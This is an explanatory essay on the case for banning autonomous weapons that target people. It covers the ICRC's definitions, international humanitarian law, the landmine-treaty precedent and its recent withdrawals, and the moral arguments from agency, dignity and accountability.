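# The call to ban autonomous weapons that target people

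## What an anti-personnel autonomous weapon is, and who wants it banned

Once someone activates it, an anti-personnel autonomous weapon selects and attacks people without anyone choosing each target. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) calls for states to return to the idea of banning these weapons specifically. It appeared on 3 December 2026 on the Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation in Geneva. Twelve days earlier, a week of talks among states in Geneva had ended without a commitment to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons of any kind. A specific ban would be narrower than the general instrument discussed at those talks because it would cover only autonomous weapons that target people.

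### How the weapon selects a target

The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, defines an autonomous weapon system (AWS) as a weapon system that selects one or more targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Many states use nearly the same wording. "Without human intervention" refers to what happens after activation, because a person always starts the process. For example, a soldier lays a mine, a sailor switches a ship's gun to automatic mode, or a drone crew launches a munition that circles over an area until it finds a target.

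Once the weapon is activated, its sensors measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound, or radio and radar signals around it. Software compares the readings with a target profile, which is the pattern of sensor data that represents the kind of thing the weapon is meant to strike. The profile for a type of military vehicle might combine its shape, its infrared or radar signature, and its speed and direction of travel. When something matches the profile, the weapon fires. Neil Davison, a scientific and policy adviser at the ICRC, also says on RCRC magazine's *Conflict Podcast* that, after activation, the sensors and software trigger the strike.

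Nothing in this sequence requires artificial intelligence. A landmine carries out every step with a pressure plate, and its target profile is a certain weight. The ICRC therefore counts mines as autonomous weapons, though unsophisticated ones. With machine learning, engineers can build the target profile by training software on examples instead of writing the criteria by hand. This allows finer distinctions but can leave the user unable to explain why one object matched and another did not.

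It is therefore imprecise to say that machines "decide", and the ICRC objects in its paper when proponents of AWS say this. According to the ICRC, a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. The problem is that this person may know little when making that decision.

A target profile describes a type of thing, never an individual. Suppose a crew sends a munition to circle above a road for two hours, with a profile that fits a particular model of truck. The crew does not know when a truck will come, where on the road the munition will strike it, who will be driving, or who will be walking past. The ICRC similarly warns that a weapon set against utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over could easily strike the same sort of truck full of fleeing civilians. Someone using a rifle or a guided missile can also make a terrible mistake, but that person has picked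 the target and the time and place of the attack.

How much this matters depends on the setting. A warship's crew has little doubt about what its gun will hit if the gun fires only at objects approaching with the speed and path of a missile. Armed forces now typically use AWS against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who watches in real time and can call off a strike. Mines are the main exception. The warship's gun still counts as an AWS when supervised, because it needs no human input to fire. The ICRC worries that AWS will be used against more kinds of target, become more mobile and operate in swarms, and that enemies will try to hack or deceive their sensors.

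### What falls outside the definition

Under the ICRC's definition, a weapon is an AWS if it strikes a target because the target fits a description, without a human having chosen that particular target. The armed drones familiar from the past two decades are mostly not AWS, because a remote pilot, who may be thousands of kilometres away, watches a video feed, picks out a target and fires. A drone that navigates by itself, or that locks on to and follows a target its operator has already marked, is not an AWS for that reason alone.

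Software that recommends targets, which militaries call decision-support systems, is also outside the definition. It sifts through surveillance data and proposes people or buildings to attack, and a human accepts or rejects each proposal. The distinction is less clear in practice, since an operator who approves every recommendation within seconds adds little judgement of their own. The ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making* (2024) proposed constraints on the design and use of such software to preserve human judgement. But a ban on anti-personnel AWS would not cover this software, so it would not end the use of AI to draw up lists of people to kill.

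### Weapons against people and weapons against objects

An anti-personnel autonomous weapon is one designed or used to apply force directly to people. An example would be a small armed drone instructed to patrol a trench line and dive at anything with the shape and body heat of a human. Such weapons are usually contrasted with anti-materiel weapons, which attack objects. A warship's close-in weapon system, a gun used against incoming missiles, is anti-materiel.

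Anti-materiel weapons kill people too. An AWS that destroys a tank will probably kill the crew. The two classes differ in what their target profiles contain, regardless of how many people die, so an army could try to evade a ban by describing its weapon as anti-vehicle and sending it after motorcycles. The ICRC's proposals partly address this problem. The words "or used" cover a weapon that was built for one purpose and turned to another, and the ICRC also wants a treaty to limit all remaining AWS to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. Without that second limit, a ban on anti-personnel AWS would be much easier to evade. *Targeting people* (2019), a briefing note from Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons policy, argued for the ban but stressed that a ban alone would not be enough.

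The case for a ban specifically on autonomous weapons that target people is partly moral and partly legal. The legal argument starts from the fact that a soldier, unlike a warship, can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds.

### The rules that already apply

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to a war may fight. It applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any weapon, and the states in the Geneva talks reaffirmed this in 2019. They disagree about whether the existing rules are enough.

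The rule of distinction permits attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Civilians may not be attacked unless they take a direct part in the fighting, and then only for as long as they do. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite advantage. A civilian lorry that an army borrows to move troops is therefore a lawful target only while it serves that purpose. Motive can also matter. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base loses protection during the theft if the aim is to help the enemy, but not if it is personal gain.

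A fighter who has surrendered, been captured, or is out of the fight through wounds or sickness is *hors de combat*, and nobody may attack them. The law prescribes no single way to surrender, and states disagree about what a white flag means. Belgium and France read it as surrender, while Canada and the United States read it as a wish to negotiate.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries and damage that are excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The expected harm includes indirect harm that the attacker can reasonably foresee.

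Precautions in attack are the steps that anyone who plans or decides on an attack must take to spare civilians. These include checking that the target is lawful, choosing the means and timing that will harm civilians least, and calling off the attack if the facts turn out to be different from what was believed.

All these rules are addressed to people who are about to attack, but an AWS may fire hours after a commander activates it. Lawyers disagree about whether the attack begins at activation or when a target trips the sensors. The ICRC holds that each engagement is a separate attack and that each begins at activation, because that is the last point at which a human can make the assessments the law requires. On this reading, a commander has to judge in advance every strike the AWS might make, over the whole area and period in which it is active. That is a demanding requirement, and a good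 part of the ICRC's case against anti-personnel AWS rests on it. A state that prefers the later starting point would have to explain who makes the judgement at that point.

### The ICRC and its blog

The ICRC, founded in 1863, is legally a private Swiss association, but states have given it public tasks. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has joined, entitle it to visit prisoners of war and interned civilians and to offer its services to the parties to a conflict. The statutes of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, adopted jointly by states and the Movement's organisations, charge it with working for the faithful application of IHL and preparing the law's further development, so proposing a new weapons treaty is part of its job.

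The ICRC's views also carry weight because it has offices in over 90 countries and sees at first hand what weapons do. It stays neutral between warring parties, so governments cannot easily dismiss its legal opinions as partisan, and military lawyers consult its commentaries on the Conventions and its study of customary law as standard works. It also has access to the UN Security Council. Mirjana Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*, a statement to the Council on 24 November, insisted on human control over the conduct of hostilities. But only states make treaties, so the ICRC has no vote on one, and a government breaks no rule by rejecting its reading of the law.

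The ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog describes itself as an ICRC platform for "analysis and debate" and publishes people from outside the organisation, so its posts are not necessarily ICRC positions. In *The machines must not choose who dies*, for example, Eberechukwu Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit scholastic and humanitarian practitioner, asked in August for a treaty that would prohibit AWS designed to target people and strictly limit the rest. The ICRC sets out its own positions in its position papers, its president's speeches and its official statements, such as the one in which the ICRC (2026) regretted that the November talks had produced no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

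The two largely agree on this subject. The ICRC as an institution has called for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons since 2021, as part of a wider treaty.

### The other advocates, and the forum where one state can say no

In August 2026 Spoljaric and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, jointly appealed for prohibitions and restrictions on AWS. The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that they described "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" as a moral red line that the world was dangerously close to crossing. Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign, wants the same ban as the ICRC, among other rules. Its *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2022) pointed to the prohibition of anti-personnel landmines as a precedent for outlawing weapons whose sensors respond to people. Pope Leo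 XIV has also urged governments to rein in such weapons.

Governments have mostly discussed the matter under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The CCW is a framework treaty, and its rules on particular weapons, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, are in five separate protocols. A working group of its parties, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), has for years been considering what diplomats call lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). A CCW ban on anti-personnel AWS would most naturally take the form of a sixth protocol, which would bind only the states that chose to join it.

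The CCW's parties take decisions by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement by objecting to it (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). A state that dislikes a proposed protocol could simply stay out of it, but the consensus rule also lets that state prevent all the others from adopting it within the CCW. Even the threat of an objection is enough to make the others water down the text. Magnus Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a newsletter article for Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty, that the word "negotiate" was dropped from the November text because Russia would not accept it, although a clear majority had backed negotiations earlier in the week.

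The consensus rule keeps the major military powers in the negotiations, which matters because a ban that none of the leading makers of AWS had joined would leave their arsenals unchanged. But the rule governs only what the parties do within the CCW, so a group of states can still write its own treaty elsewhere.

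## 1868 to 1997: earlier weapons bans and the landmine treaty

Governments have banned a few weapons outright since the nineteenth century, and the ICRC bases part of its case for new rules on three of those bans: exploding bullets (1868), blinding lasers (1995) and anti-personnel landmines (1997). States agreed the first two before armies had made much use of the weapons, but armies had been laying landmines for more than a century before the 1997 ban.

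### Exploding bullets and blinding lasers

In 1863 the Russian military invented a bullet that exploded when it hit something hard, chiefly for blowing up ammunition wagons. By 1867 it had a version that also exploded when it hit something soft, such as a human body. According to *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, an entry in the Swedish legal database lagen.nu, this bullet led to the first formal agreement to prohibit a weapon in war. In December 1868 governments meeting in St Petersburg promised not to use, in wars among themselves, any projectile under 400 grammes that was explosive or carried an inflammable charge.

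The reasoning behind the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration has remained relevant longer than the bullet it banned. An army fights to weaken the enemy's forces, and for that it only needs to disable enemy soldiers. A weapon that needlessly worsens their wounds, or makes their death certain, adds suffering without serving that purpose. The Declaration, which the ICRC reproduces in its treaty database, calls the use of such weapons "contrary to the laws of humanity". It protects soldiers, so it is a precedent, now more than 150 years old, for banning a weapon because of what it does to combatants.

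The 1868 text set its limit by weight and made no exception for bullets fired at wagons. The customary rule that the ICRC identifies today is narrower and prohibits only the anti-personnel use of bullets that explode within the human body. The law therefore now distinguishes between people and objects, much as the ICRC proposes for autonomous weapons.

The fourth protocol of the CCW prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and damage equipment. The ICRC counts this protocol and the St Petersburg Declaration as the most successful examples of humanitarian disarmament. Nobody had fielded either weapon, so no army had to give one up, and every state could comply fully. This explanation fits the Declaration somewhat less well, because Russia had already developed one of the bullets it banned.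 The laser protocol is the better example, and it also shows that a forum bound by consensus can produce a ban.

But the laser protocol took little away from armies, because soldiers could still shoot the enemies they were forbidden to blind. A ban on anti-personnel AWS would be similarly easy to accept only while armies do not depend on such weapons. Stop Killer Robots argued in its advisory note that a ban would change little for most militaries because sensor-based systems that target people were not in extensive use. This argument becomes weaker as more armies field such systems.

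### From restricting mines to banning them

Rules for weapons that victims set off are older than the CCW. In 1907 states agreed that certain naval contact mines must become harmless once the user loses control of them. In 1980 the CCW's parties adopted a protocol on land mines and booby traps, which they soon judged insufficient and strengthened in 1996. The amended protocol requires armies to fence and monitor certain minefields, take other steps to keep civilians out, and limit how long some mines stay live. According to the ICRC, an overwhelming majority of states found that it still did not do enough about the indiscriminate effects of anti-personnel mines.

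A fence protects people only while somebody maintains it, and front lines move. The rules also assumed a disciplined army with time to keep records, but many of the world's mines are laid by forces that don't fit that description. The CCW could not adopt stricter rules because every party had to agree and the states that used mines most would not, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Campaigners led by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) wanted a complete prohibition instead.

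Canada hosted a conference for sympathetic governments in Ottawa on 3–5 October 1996, with 50 states taking part and 24 observing. At the closing session, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, called for states to negotiate and sign a ban by the end of 1997. The Austrian delegation had brought a draft but had not formally circulated it. The draft went out to governments worldwide in November with only minor changes, and a "core group" of friendly states supported the process (United Nations, 2010). Delegations adopted the final text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed.

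On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed the landmine treaty in Ottawa. It entered into force on 1 March 1999, faster than any earlier multilateral arms treaty. According to Canada's Library of Parliament, cited in Global Rift, the process depended on partnership with civil society groups, a coalition of like-minded small and middle powers, and a choice to avoid the UN's consensus-bound disarmament bodies. Advocates of negotiating a treaty on AWS outside the CCW have this model in mind. It worked because governments that opposed a ban could not stop the others from adopting one, but this also meant that several of the countries with the largest armies never joined.

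### What the treaty prohibits

The Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Treaty or Ottawa Convention, forbids its parties to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances". They may not help anyone else do so. Each party must destroy its stocks within four years and clear its mined land within ten, though it may ask for more time to clear the land. States cannot exempt themselves from any part of the treaty when they join.

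The landmine treaty, in the text published by UNMAS, the UN's mine action service, defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to explode because of "the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and to disable, wound or kill whoever is there. The definition depends on what sets the mine off, so a mine that a watching soldier detonates by remote control falls outside the ban, even if it contains the same explosive and kills the same people. The 1996 protocol had covered mines "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person. The treaty's drafters dropped "primarily", a word that would have let a government claim that its mine had some other main purpose.

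The treaty allows mines designed to be set off by vehicles, even if they carry an anti-handling device, which explodes when a person tampers with the mine. This exemption has a humanitarian reason, since a pedestrian is far too light to set off a typical anti-vehicle mine. But a bus can set one off just as a troop carrier can. The exemption also reflects armies' unwillingness to give up these mines.

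The ICRC points to the same pattern in other treaties. The 2008 convention on cluster munitions, for example, exempts certain weapons whose few submunitions are each designed to detect and engage "a single target object", which legal commentators take to mean vehicles and equipment. In the ICRC's view, none of these bans has held back the development of similar technology for use against objects.

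### What it has achieved

The treaty has 162 parties, more than four-fifths of the world's states. Ninety-four of them have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), the ICBL's annual survey. Global Rift reports that 32 parties have cleared every known minefield on their territory, most recently Croatia in March 2026. Work continues elsewhere. In 2025, deminers cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

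However, casualties are rising again. Landmines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest figure since 2020 and 10% more than in 2024. At least 1,955 of them died, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026). ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that about 84% of the casualties were civilians, and half of the civilians were children.

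These totals are a poor measure of the treaty on their own, because they include casualties from shells, bombs and other ordnance that failed to explode. Of the 6,279 casualties that Landmine Monitor recorded for 2024, factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540, triple the 2020 figure, and improvised mines that victims set off caused 2,077. Myanmar and Syria, which have not joined the treaty, accounted for just over half of the casualties in 2025, and many of the Syrian victims were people returning home after the fighting. The ICRC credits the treaty with a vast decrease in mine victims since 1997. The destruction of stockpiles makes that plausible, but casualties also rise and fall as wars start and end.

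The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have never joined the landmine treaty. In 2025, Landmine Monitor listed 12 states outside the treaty as producers or potential producers of anti-personnel mines. Four of them (India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea) appeared to be actively producing or developing them. For years the treaty still influenced states that had not signed it. The major holdouts largely avoided using anti-personnel mines, and the United States had already stopped exporting them in 1992. Russia has since laid mines extensively in Ukraine, and in late 2024 the United States announced two transfers of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine.

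### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Until recently, no state had left the treaty. On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving it. In the *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (Poland's Ministry of National Defence, 2025), they argued that threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had significantly increased, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" to use new weapons and solutions. They promised to keep observing IHL, including its protection of civilians.

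Finland gave notice in July 2025 that it would leave the landmine treaty. President Stubb acknowledged in *Statement by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb* that the country faced no immediate military threat. But Finland has a long border with Russia, which is not a party to the treaty, and Stubb said Finns had seen how Russia wages war. Finland would keep its mines in storage and lay none in peacetime. The five withdrawals took effect between late December 2025, when Lithuania left, and 20 February 2026, when Poland did.

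Ukraine could not leave in the same way. Withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, but a state at war at that point remains bound until the war ends. Ukraine instead told the UN that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not permit. The ICBL's researchers have found that Ukraine is using anti-personnel mines.

Five states have left a treaty with more than 160 parties, and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined in the meantime. The departures matter because all five states are close to Russia, an adversary that kept anti-personnel mines and uses them. States in that position risk the most by giving up mines. The ICRC itself says anti-personnel mines survive because military powers are reluctant to renounce them before potential adversaries do. An opponent of a ban on AWS can fairly say that the same governments would be under the same pressure if Russia had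 autonomous weapons and they did not. The landmine treaty suggests that a ban without the major powers can lead to the destruction of enormous stockpiles and still lose members when they expect to need the weapon.

### How far the analogy with mines holds

Mines meet the ICRC's definition of an AWS. *Ban autonomous armed robots*, an early appeal by Bolton, Nash and Moyes published by Article 36, described what mines share with more advanced weapons as "killing by machine", whether the signal is the pressure of a foot or a shape on an infra-red sensor. Some of the reasons for banning mines may not apply to newer AWS.

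The biggest difference between mines and autonomous weapons is that a mine cannot discriminate at all. A pressure plate reacts the same way to a soldier and to a child who is heavy enough, whereas a camera with good software might recognise a rifle or a uniform. Defenders of autonomous weapons can therefore argue that states banned mines for being crude, and that better sensors are the remedy. Stop Killer Robots replies that a weapon that attacks everyone in an area is as indiscriminate as a mine, while the software in one that attacks only certain people has to judge context, such as whether a man with a rifle is fighting or surrendering. The first half of this reply follows directly from the experience with mines, but the second needs a separate argument about what sensors can recognise.

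A defender might also propose using AWS against people only where there are no civilians. The mine precedent is more useful here, because the 1996 protocol relied on fences and monitoring to keep civilians out of minefields, and most states concluded that this was not enough. Stop Killer Robots expects exclusion zones to be just as unreliable for AWS and objects that they shift the burden of avoiding harm onto civilians. Still, an army that watches a small area for an hour has a much better chance of keeping civilians out than one that leaves a minefield behind for years.

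The analogy with landmines is weakest on duration. Much of the public revulsion at mines came from the harm they did after wars had ended, to farmers and to children who mistook them for toys. A drone that circles for two hours and then runs out of power leaves no minefield, though it may leave an unexploded warhead. The states that wrote the Mine Ban Treaty refused to exempt mines that switch themselves off, so they did not think a time limit fully solved the problem. But a campaign against autonomous weapons cannot count on decades of visible victims to persuade governments, and in that respect it is more like the campaign against blinding lasers.

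Mobility makes AWS more dangerous than mines in one way. People can map a minefield, mark it and walk around it, but they cannot avoid a weapon that searches for them. On the other hand, an operator may be able to stop an AWS as long as the radio link works, while nobody can call back a mine after laying it. One attraction of autonomy is that the weapon keeps working when the enemy jams that link, but the operator then cannot recall it either.

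Enforcement would also be harder. Governments could count mines, blow them up and report the total. An anti-personnel AWS may differ from a human-piloted drone only in its software, so destroying stockpiles would prove much less.

The legal technique is the precedent that carries over best to autonomous weapons. States can ban a weapon according to what triggers it, protect people more strictly than objects, and let armies keep anti-materiel versions. Bolton and colleagues would have also extended the prohibition to anti-vehicle mines, because they objected to any machine deciding to kill. On that view, even an AWS that never mistook a civilian for a soldier would be unacceptable. The Mine Ban Treaty gives this view limited support, since states banned anti-personnel mines chiefly for what they did to civilians.

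## 2009 to 2019: the moral case against machines that target people

The objection to any machine deciding to kill is a little older than the appeal by Bolton and colleagues. In September 2009 four academics, Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro, Noel Sharkey and Robert Sparrow, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). Its *Mission Statement* (2009) asked governments to start discussing limits on military robots and proposed a ban on armed autonomous systems only as one item for that discussion. The reason given was that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people".

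Others soon took up the idea. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, published its first report against what it calls fully autonomous weapons in November 2012. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy, presented a ban as part of a wider duty to keep each attack under "meaningful human control", a phrase that spread quickly through the debate. That same year Christof Heyns, a South African law professor serving as the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, recommended national moratoria in a report to the Human Rights Council. ICRAC (2014) replaced its request for a discussion with a demand for a treaty banning autonomous weapons in all circumstances.

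Most of these proposals set limits based on human control, whatever the target was. A separate rule for weapons that target people gained support later, with an ethics report from the ICRC in 2018 and Article 36's briefing note *Targeting people* in 2019. Both rely on arguments about human agency, dignity and moral responsibility that would apply even to a weapon that never hit the wrong person. Heyns's *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017) separates the question "Can they do it?" from "Should they do it?" Whether machines can apply IHL is part of the first question, and the moral case is mostly about the second.

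### A person must decide on each killing

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, gave an early and full statement of the argument from human agency. He starts from the premise that nobody may take a life without an informed and considered decision about that particular use of force, and adds that no one can pass this duty on to a machine. An officer may delegate authority to a subordinate because the subordinate can answer for what follows and the officer still has to supervise. A machine cannot answer for anything, so the chain of authority has to stop at a human. Nobody has made an informed and considered decision about the people an autonomous weapon attacks, so Asaro concludes that using one to kill is wrong, however accurate it is.

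The argument depends largely on whether each killing needs its own decision. Asaro compares the decision to kill with a trial. He argues that even if software could apply the criminal code more consistently than judges do, a defendant would still be entitled to have a human consider whether the rules fit the case. Heyns compares AWS with the mandatory death penalty, which human rights bodies reject because a legislature decides in advance that everyone who meets certain criteria must die. He also cites a 2006 ruling in which Germany's constitutional court struck down a law allowing the defence minister to have a hijacked airliner shot down, partly because doing so would violate the dignity of the people on board. Heyns himself objects that such a law settles the passengers' fate in advance, while the case is still hypothetical. Someone who programs or activates an AWS likewise makes decisions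 about people and circumstances they can only imagine.

These comparisons are suggestive, but a battle differs from a trial. Heyns accepts that war calls for emergency decisions, and he requires only that somebody deliberate at some point in the process leading to an attack, not before every shot. Asaro wants a human decision "in each and every case". A commander who studies a trench, sees only enemy soldiers in it and releases a munition to operate for ten minutes meets, or nearly meets, Heyns's standard but not Asaro's.

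The lawyers Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman objected that the whole argument comes down to a moral principle that people either accept or do not. Asaro answered that the principle is already implicit in IHL, which is addressed to humans and calls for their judgement. This is not very convincing, because treaties written when only humans could aim weapons would address humans in any case. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay on ICRAC's website that the committee has not endorsed, more candidly concedes that worries about accuracy would justify regulating AWS and deploying them slowly, but not a categorical ban. The ban needs a new principle of human control, which nobody had to state before because nothing had threatened it.

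Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made the best-known case on the other side. He is not in favour of any lethal weapons, but he calls the present level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable". In a guest article for IEEE Spectrum, *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, he argued that if autonomous weapons could reduce it, there might be a moral imperative to use them, and a ban would be premature. He has proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack it classed as a breach of international humanitarian law.

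Heyns opposes such weapons, but he gives a good example of what Arkin has in mind. A soldier comes across a stranger who may or may not be a fighter and, out of fear, shoots at once. A robot has no life to lose, so it could move closer and shoot only if the stranger fired first. Over a whole war, this restraint might save a great many people.

Asaro's two practical answers are that remote control also removes much of soldiers' fear by taking them out of danger, and that if software becomes better than soldiers at telling civilians from fighters, they can consult it before they fire. Both answers require a radio link and enough time. The essay on ICRAC's website points out that links fail, that a very small robot may not be able to send a usable picture, and that a missile may get a clear view of its target only in the last split second. These are some of the situations in which armies most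 want autonomy.

Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), which goes through sixteen arguments against a ban, adds that emotions also hold soldiers back. Most people are reluctant to kill, and troops have refused to fire on their own population, whereas a dictator's robots would fire. But the studies behind the claim of reluctance are largely about killing enemy combatants. Human Rights Watch assumes that soldiers are even more reluctant to kill civilians. That is plausible, but it does not settle whether soldiers spare more civilians out of mercy than they kill out of fear and anger.

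Heyns considers the harder case, in which machines clearly do better than humans. He admits that a ban could then lead to more deaths, but he would keep it anyway. States prohibit torture even though someone can always imagine a case in which it would save people, and he thinks giving machines power over life and death is wrong in a similar way. He also fears that societies whose machines do the killing would have less reason to avoid war. The comparison with torture will persuade mainly those who already see machine killing as a comparable wrong. For anyone else, the civilians who would die under the ban are a strong objection, and defenders of the moral case have no good answer to it. They can only say that these civilians are still hypothetical. In 2018 the ICRC described the claims of reduced risk as contentious because evidence for them was lacking.

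### A person is more than sensor data

The argument from dignity is about how people are killed, including soldiers whom the enemy may lawfully kill. Heyns holds that every human being is a separate and irreplaceable individual, and nobody may treat a person as an object to be cleared away. Someone who has lost legal protection from attack still has this dignity. Respecting it requires an attacker who can at least recognise the target as a human being and hold back. An autonomous weapon can only match sensor readings to a profile. Heyns told a CCW meeting in 2016 that its targets "become zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons".

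Heyns uses an episode from December 1943 to illustrate what would be lost. The German fighter pilot Franz Stigler caught up with a badly damaged American bomber. The law permitted him to shoot it down, and doing so would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety. Heyns says that armed force today must be lawful and that a human being must also think it warranted, and an autonomous weapon system removes the second requirement.

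Sparrow observed in *Robots and Respect* that many people feel there is something wrong with robots killing people even when it is clear who is responsible. The dignity argument tries to explain that feeling. It objects to the process that leads the weapon to fire, whereas earlier weapons bans were based on injuries. Governments prohibited exploding bullets and landmines because of what they did to their victims, but a bullet from an autonomous weapon makes the same wound as any other.

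Artillery seems to be a counterexample. A gunner who fires a shell at a position twenty kilometres away never sees the people there, and they cannot plead with the gunner. The same is true of a long-range missile. Heyns concedes that people under attack in modern war often have no real chance of appealing to anyone's humanity, but says that the hope of it has never completely disappeared, and that living with the prospect of death by algorithm would diminish everyone. This offers little comfort to someone under bombardment. A better reply is that the gunner, or whoever gave the order, chose to attack that place at that moment and could have chosen otherwise. But this repeats the agency argument, so the appeal to dignity adds little of its own in the case of artillery.

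Critics also point out that IHL allows attacks on combatants because of their status. A soldier who shoots at an enemy uniform is also responding to a category, and knows nothing about the person wearing it. Supporters of a ban can answer that permission to kill combatants has never covered every means of killing them, as the St Petersburg Declaration shows. That answer establishes that states may protect combatants from certain weapons, but not that being selected by a sensor wrongs a soldier in the way that needless suffering does.

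The legal basis for a right to dignity is also uneven. Heyns notes that the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights protects dignity explicitly, while the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights mentions it only in passing and the European Convention on Human Rights does not recognise it as a right. He adds that the issue has particular significance for Africa, because wealthy states might send machines against people in poorer states who have only their own bodies to fight with. This is a real concern about fairness, but it also applies to remotely piloted drones.

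### Someone must be answerable

If one person kills another, somebody should be able to explain why, and accept the blame if the reason was bad. People can fairly answer only for what they intended or could have foreseen. But whoever activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly whom it will attack, where or when, and the programmer and manufacturer know even less. It would make no sense to put the machine on trial. So an autonomous weapon may kill someone without anyone being fully answerable for the death.

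Human Rights Watch argued that it would often be hard to hold anyone legally responsible for harm caused by an autonomous weapon. A war crime requires a guilty state of mind as well as an act, and a machine has no state of mind. Prosecutors could convict a commander who used the weapon intending to kill civilians, but would struggle to convict one whose weapon did something unforeseen. Commanders are also responsible for crimes by subordinates that they should have prevented, but that doctrine applies only when the subordinate is capable of committing a crime. Victims could sue, but governments and their contractors are largely immune, at least in the United States. Human Rights Watch considers a compensation fund inadequate because it could pay victims without assigning blame.

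Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that someone always launches the weapon and can be held responsible for doing so. They also ask why an army should give up a weapon that reduces harm merely so that there is someone to punish when it goes wrong. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) partly accepts the first point, saying that armies already hold commanders responsible for the weapons they use and that this addresses legal responsibility to some extent.

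For the ICRC, moral responsibility requires more than a causal explanation. If an autonomous weapon kills four soldiers on a hillside, its operator can explain that they matched the target profile, but not why anyone thought it right to kill those four at that moment, because nobody considered the question. Article 36 adds that it is unfair to hold someone formally responsible for a system they could not properly understand or control. Human supervision doesn't fully solve the problem because, according to the ICRC, operators come to trust automated systems too much and may treat the computer as an authority that relieves them of the moral burden.

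This is the weakest of the moral arguments for a ban, because states could close much of the gap with other rules. They could make whoever activates an AWS liable for everything it does, and permit only predictable weapons that work in a small area for a short time, so that a commander could foresee fairly well what they would do. But if a weapon's software keeps learning after deployment, earlier tests no longer show how it will behave, and the ICRC argues that this would effectively cut the link between what the user intends and what happens. That is a reason to prohibit unpredictable weapons in general, whether they attack people or radars.

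### Why the type of target matters

The ICRC's report grew out of a two-day meeting with independent experts in Geneva in August 2017. It covers factors that affect whether an AWS is ethically acceptable, such as how long it stays active, how far it can roam and whether civilians are nearby. The ICRC concluded that the type of target is perhaps the most important factor, because concerns about agency, dignity and responsibility are most acute when the weapon attacks people directly.

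The argument from dignity is the simplest, because reducing a target to a signal violates dignity when the target is a person but not when it is a radar. Human agency also matters most when the target is a person, since someone with an enemy soldier in their sights can still decide to spare them for reasons that go beyond the law. Responsibility is harder to uphold when the targets are people, because their status can change quickly. This makes it harder for users to foresee whom the weapon will attack, and so to justify the result. A profile for "enemy combatant" would have to cover soldiers, guerrillas and civilians who have joined the fighting, but exclude the same people once they are *hors de combat*. The ICRC thought it highly doubtful that anyone could program this.

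The ICRC wrote that the combined concerns were "perhaps precluding" the development and use of anti-personnel autonomous weapon systems. It also said that the same concerns might limit anti-materiel weapons, depending on the risk to human life. It did not ask for a ban until 2021.

The agency argument, taken strictly, rules out autonomous weapons that target equipment as well as those that target people, which is awkward for a ban that covers only the second kind. If it is wrong to kill three soldiers because their bodies match a profile, it is unclear why it is acceptable to kill them because their tank does. Stigler spared an aircraft with men inside it, and an autonomous anti-materiel weapon would have shot it down. One can reply that the profile of a tank does not represent a person, that tanks are easier to identify, and that civilians seldom drive them. The last two are good practical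 reasons for treating the weapons differently, but they concern the risk of mistakes, and the moral arguments were not supposed to depend on that risk.

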